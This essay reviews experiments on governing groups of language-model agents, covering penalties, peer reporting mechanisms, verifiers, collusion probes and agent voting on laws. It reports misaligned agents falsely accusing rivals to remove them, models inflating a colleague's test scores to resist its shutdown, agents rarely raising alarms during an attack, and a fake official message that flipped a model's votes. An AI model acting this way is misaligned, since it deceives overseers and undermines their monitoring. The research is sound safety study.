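The contract comes closest to an agreed fine. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector give 2 points to the cooperator, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The fine is the same for every offence, including the first, so a contract can work without graduated penalties.

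Personal histories helped much less, which weakens the case for penalties that depend on a record. When agents could see that a new partner had defected in the previous round, they defected against it 80 to 100 percent of the time. That is close to the maximum penalty for one offence, rather than the gradual escalation Ostrom admired. Agents also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. More information about the past made matters slightly worse. If these models are typical, it would be safer to let a program keep the record and set the penalty than to leave both to the agents.

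Teo's results are the least likely to carry over to newer models. The Qwen models are small and old, and none of them reliably reduced its contribution in a final round, whereas Teo cites a separate benchmark in which more capable models do defect at the end of a game. The market experiment used newer models, though these have also since been replaced. Its finding that agents respond when collusion is no longer profitable fits the results of *CoopEval*, but the exact drop from 50 to 5.6 percent is specific to the three models and the set of thresholds tested.

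*Restitution Over Deterrence* compares different kinds of penalty using some more recent models. Its agents share a simulated fishery with one greedy outsider. When left alone, the outsider reduced the stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure from the other agents didn't prevent this. When a majority vote could immediately return the offender's catch to the water, outcomes improved between 2.7 and 4.3 times across four families of models, with eight runs each. Delaying the return or expelling the outsider worked less well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it, so some newer models may need less formal enforcement.

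Returning the catch repairs the damage even if the offender learns nothing, so it doesn't rely on deterrence or shame. The Japanese villages McKean studied took back the illegal harvest in addition to the sake and the fine. Nobody can give back a minute's capacity on the schedule service, but the companies could deduct the excess from the offender's next allowance.

### Four requirements for a sanction

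In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Truong, Huang and colleagues argue that researchers should test agents together with the institution that governs them. They point out that agents can each behave well and still ruin a shared resource together. They focus on sanctions because sanctions give rules consequences, but they don't call for more punishment. They claim that a sanction depends on surrounding functions that make it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

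Researchers have tested these four properties very unevenly.

A sanction is interpretable if the agent can understand its reason and remedy. The notices in the market experiment explained both well, but no firm paid the same fines without an explanation, so the notices' contribution is unknown. Teo tried calling the penalty a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" and found no consistent effect, but a test of labels provides very little evidence about explanations.

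None of the experiments described here really tested legitimacy. In the market experiment, researchers imposed the ladder of penalties on the firms. Agents in *CoopEval* proposed contracts and voted on them, and a majority imposed restitution in the fishery, but neither experiment compared a penalty the agents chose with the same penalty imposed from outside. Dal Bó and colleagues made that comparison with students by overriding some votes at random, a method that would work just as well with agents.

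Proportionality has been only partly tested. Restitution did better than expulsion, and it matches the size of the offence because it takes back what the offender took. But the two penalties also differ in what happens to the fish, so proportionality may not explain the result. The market ladder was roughly proportional to a firm's record, but there was no flatter set of penalties to compare it with.

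The market ladder was also reversible, and firms made some use of this, earning 30 credits and spending 24. Nobody tested the ladder without credits or expiry dates. Ostrom's villages give us reason to expect that forgiveness helps, because a member who can regain good standing has something to protect. An experiment could easily test whether this also applies to an agent with a profit target.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* proposes varying the models, the resource, the group's make-up, the form of enforcement and the routes to repair. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) likewise suggests running matched populations of agents under different institutions. For the market game, a first step would be to rerun the same pairs of firms with the same notices and credits, but replace the ladder with a flat fine set so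 that a persistent offender pays the same total. A second set of runs could keep the notices and drop the fines.

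## Can agents be relied on to report one another?

In the market experiment, a program could look for collusion in published prices and quantities. Violations of many norms, such as the freight companies' rule on "urgent" requests, don't show up in such data, so enforcement depends on someone who knows more. On the canals Ostrom studied, that person was often the farmer next in line for water. Her fourth principle requires monitors to be users or answer to the users, and it has the strongest support in the field studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed.

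AI agents can be relied on to report one another only if their reports are checked. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let competing agents report one another for breaking rules, and some falsely reported rivals to get rid of them. The reports became more useful when a separate program checked them and gave less weight to agents that had made false reports before.

### Three competitions

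In the first of Ye and Steinhardt's three simulated environments, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network. Each round, 64 simulated users (also language models) vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things. In the second environment, agents run rival chatbots. Two of them answer the same request, five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner gets a point. The rules here, based on OpenAI's policies, forbid harmful content and violations of privacy.

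In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each round, an agent can take up to 100 fish, and the lake replaces at most 225. Twenty agents taking the maximum would empty it in two rounds. The rules call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Half the agents in every simulation were misaligned, meaning they tended to act in ways their operators wouldn't want. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning, or further training, finished models on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code that had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fish. The well-behaved agents in the same simulations had similar training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain the differences between them. Other misaligned agents had no special training but received an instruction to win at all costs. Two stronger versions of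 that instruction hinted, or said outright, that reports could eliminate competitors.

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Any agent could report another by naming it and giving a reason. In the first set of simulations, a single report removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

### False reports against competitors

In the marketing and chatbot competitions, the fine-tuned misaligned agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the well-behaved ones, although nobody had trained or told them to. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. One misaligned agent justified a report by writing that "it's always good to eliminate competition". When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different base model, the misaligned agents also filed mostly false reports in both competitions.

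In the fishery, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt interpret this contrast with the advertising setting as a sign that the agents report strategically. An advertiser can gain votes when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor followed the rules. But a fisher who takes too much threatens everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders.

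Another possible explanation is that accurate reports are easier to make in the fishery, because fishers see every other agent's last catch, while advertisers see only the most popular posts. This can't be the full explanation, because agents told to win at all costs had the same information and filed far more false reports in the fishery. They removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

The agents' strategy was probably crude, though. They seem to have grasped that removing rivals could help them, but not how much. Removing an honest fisher also leaves more fish for the others, yet the fine-tuned agents mostly didn't try it. Their rate of false reports also didn't change noticeably with the number of competitors, although removing one rival out of 15 is worth much more than removing one out of 63.

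The counts of false reports are somewhat uncertain too. Ye and Steinhardt had another model, GPT-5 mini, decide which agents had broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and most of the disagreements were violations that GPT-5 mini had missed, so some reports counted as false were probably true.

The fishery most resembles Ostrom's canals, where the next farmer in line had his own reasons to watch for real violations. A deceptive advertisement mainly harms the people who believe it, and a rival advertiser gains as much from a false accusation as from a true one. Peer monitoring should therefore work better where a violation harms the other users, as when an agent floods the schedule service. But the freight companies also compete for customers, which gives their agents a reason to accuse one another falsely.

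### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the system that removes every reported agent Naive. They compared it with four others.

Checked sends each report to a verifier, a very small language model that reads the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason. The system removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. Every report requires a check. An agent whose report fails can file another in the next round.

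Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This stops persistent liars quickly, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake and an agent whose accurate report the verifier wrongly rejects.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation between 0 and 1. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. Once the score reaches two-thirds, the verifier checks the accused. The system then updates each reporter's reputation and resets the score to zero. A new agent has a reputation of exactly two-thirds, so its first report is enough to trigger a check.

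EscRepVote works in the same way, except that each false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

### How the cost of a false report rises

The reputation is an estimate of how likely an agent's next report is to be valid. Call the number of valid reports so far *v* and the number of false ones *f*. With no record to go on, the system treats a new agent as if it had already filed *α* valid reports and *β* false ones. Ye and Steinhardt set these at 2 and 1, which gives the starting reputation of 2/3. After that, the reputation is

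*ρ* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *c*)

where *c* is the total cost of the false reports. RepVote counts a false report the same as a valid one, so *c* = *f*. This leaves an obvious loophole, because an agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep a reputation of 2/3 forever.

One response is to multiply each false report by a factor *k*, so that *c* = *kf*. The loophole becomes smaller, but an agent that always mixes valid and false reports in the same proportion still settles at a fixed reputation. EscRepVote therefore charges *k* for the first false report, 2*k* for the second, 3*k* for the third and so on. The total is

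*c* = *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*) = *kf*(*f* + 1) / 2

Ye and Steinhardt used *k* = 3. The table shows what happens to several records under the three rules.

| Record | Equal weight | False reports count triple | Escalating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 valid, 1 false | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 valid, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
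| 40 valid, 40 false | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

For the agent with four valid and four false reports, the escalating penalty is 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 30, and its reputation is 6/37, or about 0.16. It would take five reports from agents like this to trigger one check. The agent with nine valid reports and one false one keeps a reputation of 0.73, so one report from it still triggers a check immediately.

The formula also gives the number of valid reports an agent needs to make up for its false ones. With starting values of 2 and 1, its reputation stays at 2/3 or above only if *v* is at least 2*c*. Four false reports therefore require 8 valid ones under equal weighting, 24 if false reports count triple, and 60 under escalation. An agent that files 100 reports and keeps its reputation at 2/3 or above throughout can include at most 33 false ones under equal weighting, 14 under triple weighting and 5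 under escalation. For 1,000 reports, the limits are 333, 142 and 17.

This strictness eventually penalizes honest agents too. Suppose an agent is right 19 times out of 20 and makes its mistakes at regular intervals. After its sixth mistake, at report 120, its reputation falls to 0.64, and a single report from it no longer triggers a check. If it continues this way, its reputation will approach zero. Simulations of 15 rounds are probably too short for this to matter much, but a system that ran for months would need to let old mistakes expire, as Harré's decaying counter does. Expiry would also let a patient liar recover its reputation.

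### Which method worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested the five mechanisms in each environment with four kinds of misaligned agent, one fine-tuned and one for each of the three instructions. This made twelve settings, and they ran each eight times. They scored a mechanism by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing agents that followed the rules. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means that the mechanism removes, on average, about twice the share of rule-breakers that random removal would for the same share of compliant agents lost.

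Naive scored below 1 in five of the twelve settings, so acting on every report can be worse than acting on none. Checked did at least as well as Naive in all twelve and came first in the marketing and chatbot competitions when agents were told only to win at all costs.

Backfire came first in five of the twelve settings but also had the lowest score of all. It scored 6.83 when chatbot agents were explicitly told to abuse the reports, because agents that lie constantly soon expose themselves. Against the fine-tuned agents in the same competition, it scored 0.72, worse than random.

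EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in the twelfth it missed second place by 0.01. Its lowest score was 1.77. It beat RepVote in ten settings, although RepVote did much better against the fine-tuned agents in the fishery (7.65 versus 4.47), where most reports were accurate anyway. EscRepVote needed less work from the verifier than Checked did in eight settings, because it ignored many reports from agents with bad records.

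The case for EscRepVote is its consistency. Backfire's average score over the twelve settings is higher, about 3.0 against 2.8, so a designer who expects blatant abuse might reasonably choose it. A designer who doesn't know what kind of agent will turn up has more reason to prefer EscRepVote. The score doesn't directly measure how many rule-breakers remain at the end, and in some settings EscRepVote removed them more slowly than some alternatives did.

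It is harder to say how much the escalation contributed. EscRepVote penalizes false reports more heavily than RepVote from the start, and the penalty then rises. Ye and Steinhardt didn't simulate a version in which every false report counts triple without escalating. They did test EscRepVote with *k* = 1, which penalizes the first false report no more than RepVote does and adds an extra penalty only for later ones. That version scored higher than RepVote in six of the nine settings they tried, but with half as many runs. Scores also vary considerably between sets of runs. Against the fine-tuned advertisers, for example, the standard EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 over four. The evidence for escalation is therefore encouraging but limited.

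It also bears on only one part of Ostrom's idea, because the rising penalty applies to an accuser's credibility. Under all five mechanisms, an agent that breaks the rules faces removal at the first confirmed violation, with no warning or temporary suspension. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that later research study milder penalties, such as limiting how often an agent may act. Even for accusers, the first penalty isn't especially gentle, since one false report halves a new agent's reputation and it takes six valid reports to restore it.

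The rising penalty also doesn't inform the agents, whereas Ostrom thought a small first fine did inform people. In these simulations, agents saw a list of removed agents but didn't learn whether the verifier had upheld their own reports. An agent could guess that its report had failed if the agent it reported hadn't been removed, but it couldn't see its own reputation fall. Escalation here helps the system decide which agents to believe, but the experiment can't show whether it would deter agents from lying if they knew about it.

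### What agents leave unreported

These reputations depend only on the reports an agent files, so an agent that sees a violation and doesn't report it loses no reputation. There are at least two reasons to expect agents to stay silent.

Agents may not want to harm one another. Potter and colleagues found in 2026 that language models sometimes resist the shutdown of other agents, for example by inflating a colleague's test scores. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, confirmed that they do this more for agents they have worked well with. It also found that models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much, which suggests that the behaviour isn't specific to AI agents. It is still a problem for peer monitoring, because the agents that work together most closely can best observe one another's conduct and may be the least willing to report it. Agents working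 together may also see no reason to involve a human. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Platformer reported that an automated search had found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering raising the alarm.

Agents may also miss the same things. Two copies of a model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, so a second copy's agreement adds little evidence. Using different models only partly solves this, because they often make the same errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. After controlling for other similarities, being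 from the same company raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points on that set and 7 on another. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may well have grown as models have improved.

Other comparisons also suggest that models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the others sometimes outvoted it. These studies tested knowledge and forecasts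 rather than the detection of misconduct, where shared errors could be more or less common.

RepVote and EscRepVote add up the reputations of everyone who reports the same agent, as if each report were independent evidence. If five copies of one model misread an honest post in the same way, they will produce five reports and a high suspicion score. The verifier then has to catch the mistake, but it may misread the post too.

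An operator could also avoid the reputation penalty for false accusations by using a new agent for each one, since a newcomer's reputation of 0.67 is higher than that of an agent with one false report and fewer than six valid ones. The threat is realistic, because *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements showing that anyone can manipulate the reputation scores in existing public registries of AI agents very cheaply. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes that new identities start with little influence and gain it gradually, unless they offer stronger proof of who they are. Honest newcomers would then have to wait before anyone took their reports seriously.

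### Monitors from outside the competition

A monitor that doesn't compete with the agents gains nothing by removing one. The verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment is a limited form of outside monitor. The agents submit reports, and a program with no stake in the outcome decides whether they are right. This saves money because the verifier doesn't have to read everything, but it also misses whatever the agents don't report. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review another randomly chosen agent every few rounds. Random checks by an outsider would serve the same purpose without relying on the agents' candour.

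Verifiers have weaknesses too. Ye and Steinhardt chose a very small model because a large one would cost too much at scale, and they note that a sophisticated agent might learn to fool it. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. So a verifier should preferably come from a different developer than the agents it checks, even if that removes only some of the shared errors.

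An outside monitor could also read the agents' internal activity. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested probes, small programs that do this, on agents that had all received the same invitation to collude and could accept or refuse. When the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of innocent cases, the probe caught 45 percent of collusion attempts. If 1 case in 100 involved collusion, 10,000 checks would produce 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm with that error rate may justify a closer look but not a penalty. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which competing companies are unlikely to give each other.

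Human investigators can look more deeply, but they cost much more, and nobody could afford to use them for every disputed report. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days investigating at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

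For the freight companies, random audits would be much cheaper. Suppose each of the twenty agents marks 50 requests a week as urgent, and an auditor checks a random 2 percent of them against shipping records, about 20 a week. If half of an agent's urgent requests are falsely marked, it has about a 40 percent chance of being caught within a week and an 87 percent chance within four. The auditor could also investigate reports from other agents, starting with those whose earlier reports had held up. Privacy may be a bigger concern than expense, because each company would have to open its shipping records to someone its competitors also pay. Hiring the auditor jointly and keeping the right to dismiss it could reduce that concern, and would also satisfy Ostrom's fourth principle, because the auditor would answer to the users.

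## What happens when agents write and vote on their own rules?

The firms in the market experiment could not change their penalties, which researchers had fixed in advance. In four other experiments, language-model agents voted for a rule or a leader, and they usually did better than groups that had neither. But the benefit nearly disappeared in the one experiment that tested severe scarcity. Agents there also rejected most laws that would remove one of them, and how a ballot described a law could change the result.

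### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents voted for with rules that a program found by trial and error. In the main game, six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played for 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. An agent could also spend a token to take three away from another agent. Every ten rounds, the game eliminated the poorest agent.

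The voting groups started without rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and a proposal passed if more agents voted for it than against it. The agents voted without debate.

Other groups received a fixed set of rules from an outside search, following the method of *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). A language model writes candidate rules, a simulation scores them, and the program keeps varying the best ones. The winning set required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less, and to announce each round that they would contribute fully.

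The searched rules scored 0.472, the voted rules 0.376 and no rules 0.336. The score combines productivity, survival and conflict, but survival was the same in every run of this game, so nearly all of the difference came from the wealth the agents produced. The searched rules also scored highest in a second game, where agents gathered building materials on a grid. In a third game, about trading, neither kind of rule reliably scored higher than no rules.

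Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that contributing destroyed value. If all six agents contributed everything, each got back 7.5 tokens instead of the 10 it could have kept. The searched rules still called for contributing everything and now scored 0.477, while the voted rules scored 0.536.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules follow the incentives, because the voters can see the multiplier they are playing under, but their figures support a weaker claim. In the table below, the first two columns of scores follow from the scoring formula, assuming that nobody spends points on punishment. The other three are results from this second set of runs.

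| Multiplier | Everyone contributes everything | Nobody contributes | Searched rules | Voted rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.350 | 0.470 | 0.380 | 0.332 |
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.465 | 0.422 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.477 | 0.536 | 0.513 |

The searched rules produced almost full contributions at every multiplier. The voted rules produced partial contributions, which were apparently no lower at 0.75, where contributing destroyed value, than at 1.5. The voting groups' score was about a quarter of the way from the no-contribution score to the full-contribution score at 1.5, and about halfway at 0.75. Punishment lowered some of these scores, and roughly correcting for it puts contributions at about a third of the maximum in both cases. So the voting groups may have done better at 0.75 mainly because their rules never got agents to contribute much.

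The scores in the middle row imply how much the agents punished, although the paper's tables list no spending on punishment. At a multiplier of 1, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so only punishment can push the score below 0.475. The groups without rules lost about 230 tokens a run, which corresponds to about 58 tokens spent on punishing and three times as many taken from the targets. The voting groups spent about 11 tokens on punishing. Voted rules may therefore have helped partly by reducing wasteful punishment.

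The search also used the scoring formula, which the voters didn't have, and went through 30 rounds of trial and error, while the voters had four ballots. A designer who repeated the search at the new multiplier would presumably have found better rules, so the failure at 0.75 mostly shows the danger of keeping a rule after conditions change, whoever wrote it.

### Penalties without an enforcer

Niranjani and colleagues ran 30 groups of voting agents, ten in each of three games, and no group proposed that agents pay to punish one another. They suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. But in 29 of the 30 groups, agents adopted penalties that the system was supposed to apply for them.

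One trading group wrote that a trader who completed less than 70 percent of its goals would receive a warning. After two warnings in a row, it would lose 10 percent of its share. After three, it could face elimination if its recent average was still too low. These are graduated sanctions, and nobody had asked the agents to write them. But nothing in the simulation issued the warnings or reduced the shares, so agents read the rules and decided for themselves whether to comply.

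Ostrom's fifth principle allows penalties imposed by other users, by officials who answer to the users, or by both. A group that writes down a fine and has such an official collect it still fits the principle, so the absence of peer punishment doesn't show that agents reject sanctions.

Administrative penalties leave open who bears the burden of enforcement. Under peer punishment, the agents bear it themselves, but somebody has to provide and pay for an administrator, and these agents assumed that one already existed. That assumption would be reasonable in the freight companies' schedule service, which can cut an allowance automatically. In the simulation, it left the groups with penalties that nobody enforced, which Ostrom would not have counted as working rules.

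The count of zero in 30 is also less striking than it seems. The trading game had no action for punishing anybody. The standard prompt asking agents for amendments didn't mention punishment, but the instructions for the search listed it with its price. Proposing punishment might not have been wise anyway, since the agents without rules punished at a loss.

It is also unclear whether the punishment rule made the searched rules successful. Agents instructed to contribute 10 tokens nearly always did, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The threat of punishment may have made them comply, or the instruction alone may have been enough. A set of searched rules without the punishment clause would have settled this, but Niranjani and colleagues didn't test one.

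### Laws that software carries out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm has agents write their laws as short computer programs, which avoids the problem of penalties that exist only on paper. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven fish a round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity.

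A law goes through four steps:

1. **Proposal.** After fishing, the agents discuss the situation, and each may write a law. It can set catch limits, move resources between agents, or remove an agent from the group.
2. **Test.** Software runs the law on a copy of the current situation. If the law breaks the rules of the game, for example by creating fish from nothing, the author gets two chances to repair it.
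3. **Ratification.** The agents see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the law's immediate effects, then pass or reject it by majority vote.
4. **Execution.** The software runs each ratified law every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

Rehm tested three lakes. The first could supply 50 fish a round indefinitely, more than the 35 that five agents need. The second shrank until it supplied 32.5, so all five agents could survive only if they saved the early surplus. The third shrank until it supplied 28, enough for four agents.

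Each lake had 40 runs with lawmaking and 40 without. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, each had five runs in each condition. A run counted as a success if the group reached round 12 and nobody had starved. A group that had expelled some of its members could still succeed.

In the first lake, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5 percent (21 runs) to 75.0 percent (30 runs). Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large difference by chance. After the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, the 3.5 percent figure rises to 21 percent, so the improvement is plausible but far from established. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small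 4 fell from three to one.

Lawmaking didn't help under scarcity. In the second lake, two runs in 40 succeeded with or without it. In the third, one run succeeded with lawmaking and none without.

The agents had no difficulty thinking of laws that would reduce the number of mouths to feed. They rejected them. Rehm calls ratification the bottleneck, based on 2,171 proposals from the three lakes:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these ratified |
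|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare, such as sharing resources | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with a preview naming who goes | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents were much more willing to restrict everyone's catch. These limits were binding, because by default the software confiscated anything an agent caught above its limit. So Rehm's agents did pass enforced limits on themselves, as long as the penalty was losing fish and not losing their place in the group.

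Agents had good reason to reject some of the removals. In the third lake, 118 proposals had previews that named the agents to be removed, and 91 of those would have removed at least two at once. A full lake could feed four agents, so removing one would have been enough at first. Agents voted for these proposals about 6 percent of the time when the preview named them and 18 percent when it didn't.

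These removals also weren't punishments. The laws often selected agents by list position or length of membership, whether or not they had broken a rule. The communities Ostrom studied banished offenders only as a last resort. The votes show that agents are reluctant to sacrifice a member, but not how they would treat one that had ignored repeated warnings.

Three variations on the third lake suggest that the vote was only part of the problem. When a single agent could pass laws alone, every removal law passed, but only 6 of 40 runs succeeded. When the models could reason at length before proposing and voting, 11 succeeded, all by removing members. When the group started with 100 fish in a shared treasury, 11 succeeded, 10 of them with all five agents still present. Once the lake has finished shrinking, it supplies seven fish a round too few for five agents, a shortfall of 84 fish even if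 it lasted all 12 rounds. The treasury could therefore cover the shortfall without the group having to decide whom to remove, provided the agents managed the lake well and passed a law to share out the fish.

### The same removal, now or later

To find out why removals failed, Rehm took a law from one run and put different versions of it to a vote. The law restricts catches when the stock falls to a certain level and removes any agent that can't get enough to live on.

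In one version of the law, the stock was already below the trigger level, so the ballot's preview listed a named agent as removed. In another, the trigger level was so low that the law would do nothing yet, and the ballot listed no effects. Agents approved the first version on 39 of 472 ballots (8.3 percent) and the second on 261 of 477 (54.7 percent). When Rehm changed the law to protect the same agent, about 60 percent approved it in either form. The agents were therefore objecting to the removal, not just to a drastic law.

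The two ballots differed both in when the removal would happen and in whether they named the victim. A second round of voting separated these differences:

| | Ballot names the agent | Ballot doesn't name the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Removal takes effect now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal takes effect if the stock falls | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing mattered more, and it affects a law's consequences as well as its presentation, because a law that removes someone only in a future crisis may never remove anyone. In the fishery runs, agents ratified 66 such laws, and a removal followed only 24 of them. A voter could therefore sensibly accept the risk of a later removal but reject a certain one.

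Naming the agent at risk comes closer to a pure change in presentation, because a careful reader could identify that agent from the rest of the ballot. It made a large difference only when that agent was the voter. Approval of a deferred removal fell from 53.8 to 15.3 percent when the ballot named the voter, but only from 56.1 to 50.6 percent when it named another agent. The votes look more like self-protection than principled opposition to laws that single out an individual, though people have good reasons for such opposition and the US Constitution bars legislatures from punishing named people by statute. In the third lake, agents without extended reasoning even turned against removal laws they had proposed themselves, voting for them 66 percent of the time when the preview named only others and 19 percent when it named the proposer.

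On the deferred ballots, two-thirds of the agents who saw the law's summary mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most hadn't simply missed it. When agents saw the full code instead of the summary, approval fell from 12.3 to 4.2 percent for the immediate removal and from 74.3 to 35.4 percent for the deferred one, which still had more support.

Suppose the freight companies let their agents vote on a rule that suspends any agent with three breaches in a week. The rule doesn't name any agents, but if the service first ran it on last month's logs, the ballot could show which agents it would have suspended. If there were two, both belonging to one company, they would probably vote no. The companies would have to decide whether to show voters this preview, and that decision could determine whether the rule passes.

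### What a short note does to a vote

Rehm also kept a law fixed and changed only a note at the start of the prompt. The law removed one named agent, either the voter or another member. The paper describes the change as a single sentence, but most of the notes are short paragraphs. The table gives the share of ballots that approved the law. The first results column covers only severe scarcity, and the second combines all three scarcity levels.

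| Note | Voter's own removal, severe scarcity | Another agent's removal, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Duty to the community | 91.2% | 56.2% |
| Self-interest | 2.5% | 62.9% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 22.5% | 39.6% |
| Due process | 13.8% | 22.5% |

The notes about community and self-interest shifted agents between almost never and almost always being willing to leave. Besides stating a value, the community note calls the willingness to pass hard removal laws a virtue and promises that the community's survival will reward sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Even so, it would be unwise to read an agent's vote as a stable preference if its operator can reverse it by adding a paragraph.

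The due-process note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence of it and an earlier warning. These requirements resemble the early steps of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The note reduced approval of another agent's removal by 28 percentage points, while telling the models that the agent would not survive reduced it by 10.

But the law met none of the three requirements, so the note prohibited the removal, and agents still approved it on more than a fifth of ballots. Extended reasoning may help when the note requires due process. Under severe scarcity, it lowered approval from 30 to 18 of 70 ballots with that note, but raised it from 34 to 53 with no note. A safeguard this important shouldn't depend on how voters read a prompt. The software that tests proposals could block a vote on removal unless the log contained a violation and a warning.

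Anyone who can write to the voters can exploit the same weakness. In a small exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would change the vote of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The most effective message was a fake official correction, which falsely stated that fish were scarce, that the agent had agreed to leave, and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. A voting system for agents therefore needs to control who can add text to a ballot.

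### Voting for a norm or for a leader

Rehm's agents produced code, which the software could enforce directly. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents vote on a policy in ordinary language. Ten agents fish in a shared lake without knowing exactly how their effort affects the catch. In each round, they:

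- choose how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1;
- may pay to punish another agent that they think has violated the community's standards;
- see how hard others fished and how well they did;
- each propose a community policy, then vote on which proposal to adopt.

The winning policy appears in every agent's prompt in the next round. The agents don't discuss the proposals, so the procedure needs only two short prompts per agent. Gupta and colleagues argue that this would make it suitable for much larger groups.

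The study covered seven models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved. When the fish stock recovered slowly, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted longer if their agents started with altruistic instructions. Smaller models collapsed early whatever their instructions. When the stock recovered quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually stopped near round 30.

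Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using three of the models, to see which parts kept groups going. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from one another's results lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from one another lasted 17.6, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. But the benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32.3.

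The quoted policies show agents revising a norm as the lake changed. DeepSeek-R1's agents began by calling for maximum effort, cut the target to 0.6 by round 10, and allowed up to 0.65 by round 40. GPT-4o's agents also began at the maximum but took until round 30 to reach 0.6, and such a delay is harmful when the stock is shrinking. This is better evidence of responsiveness than the change of multiplier in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, because the same group adjusted its rule over time, but there are only a handful of examples.

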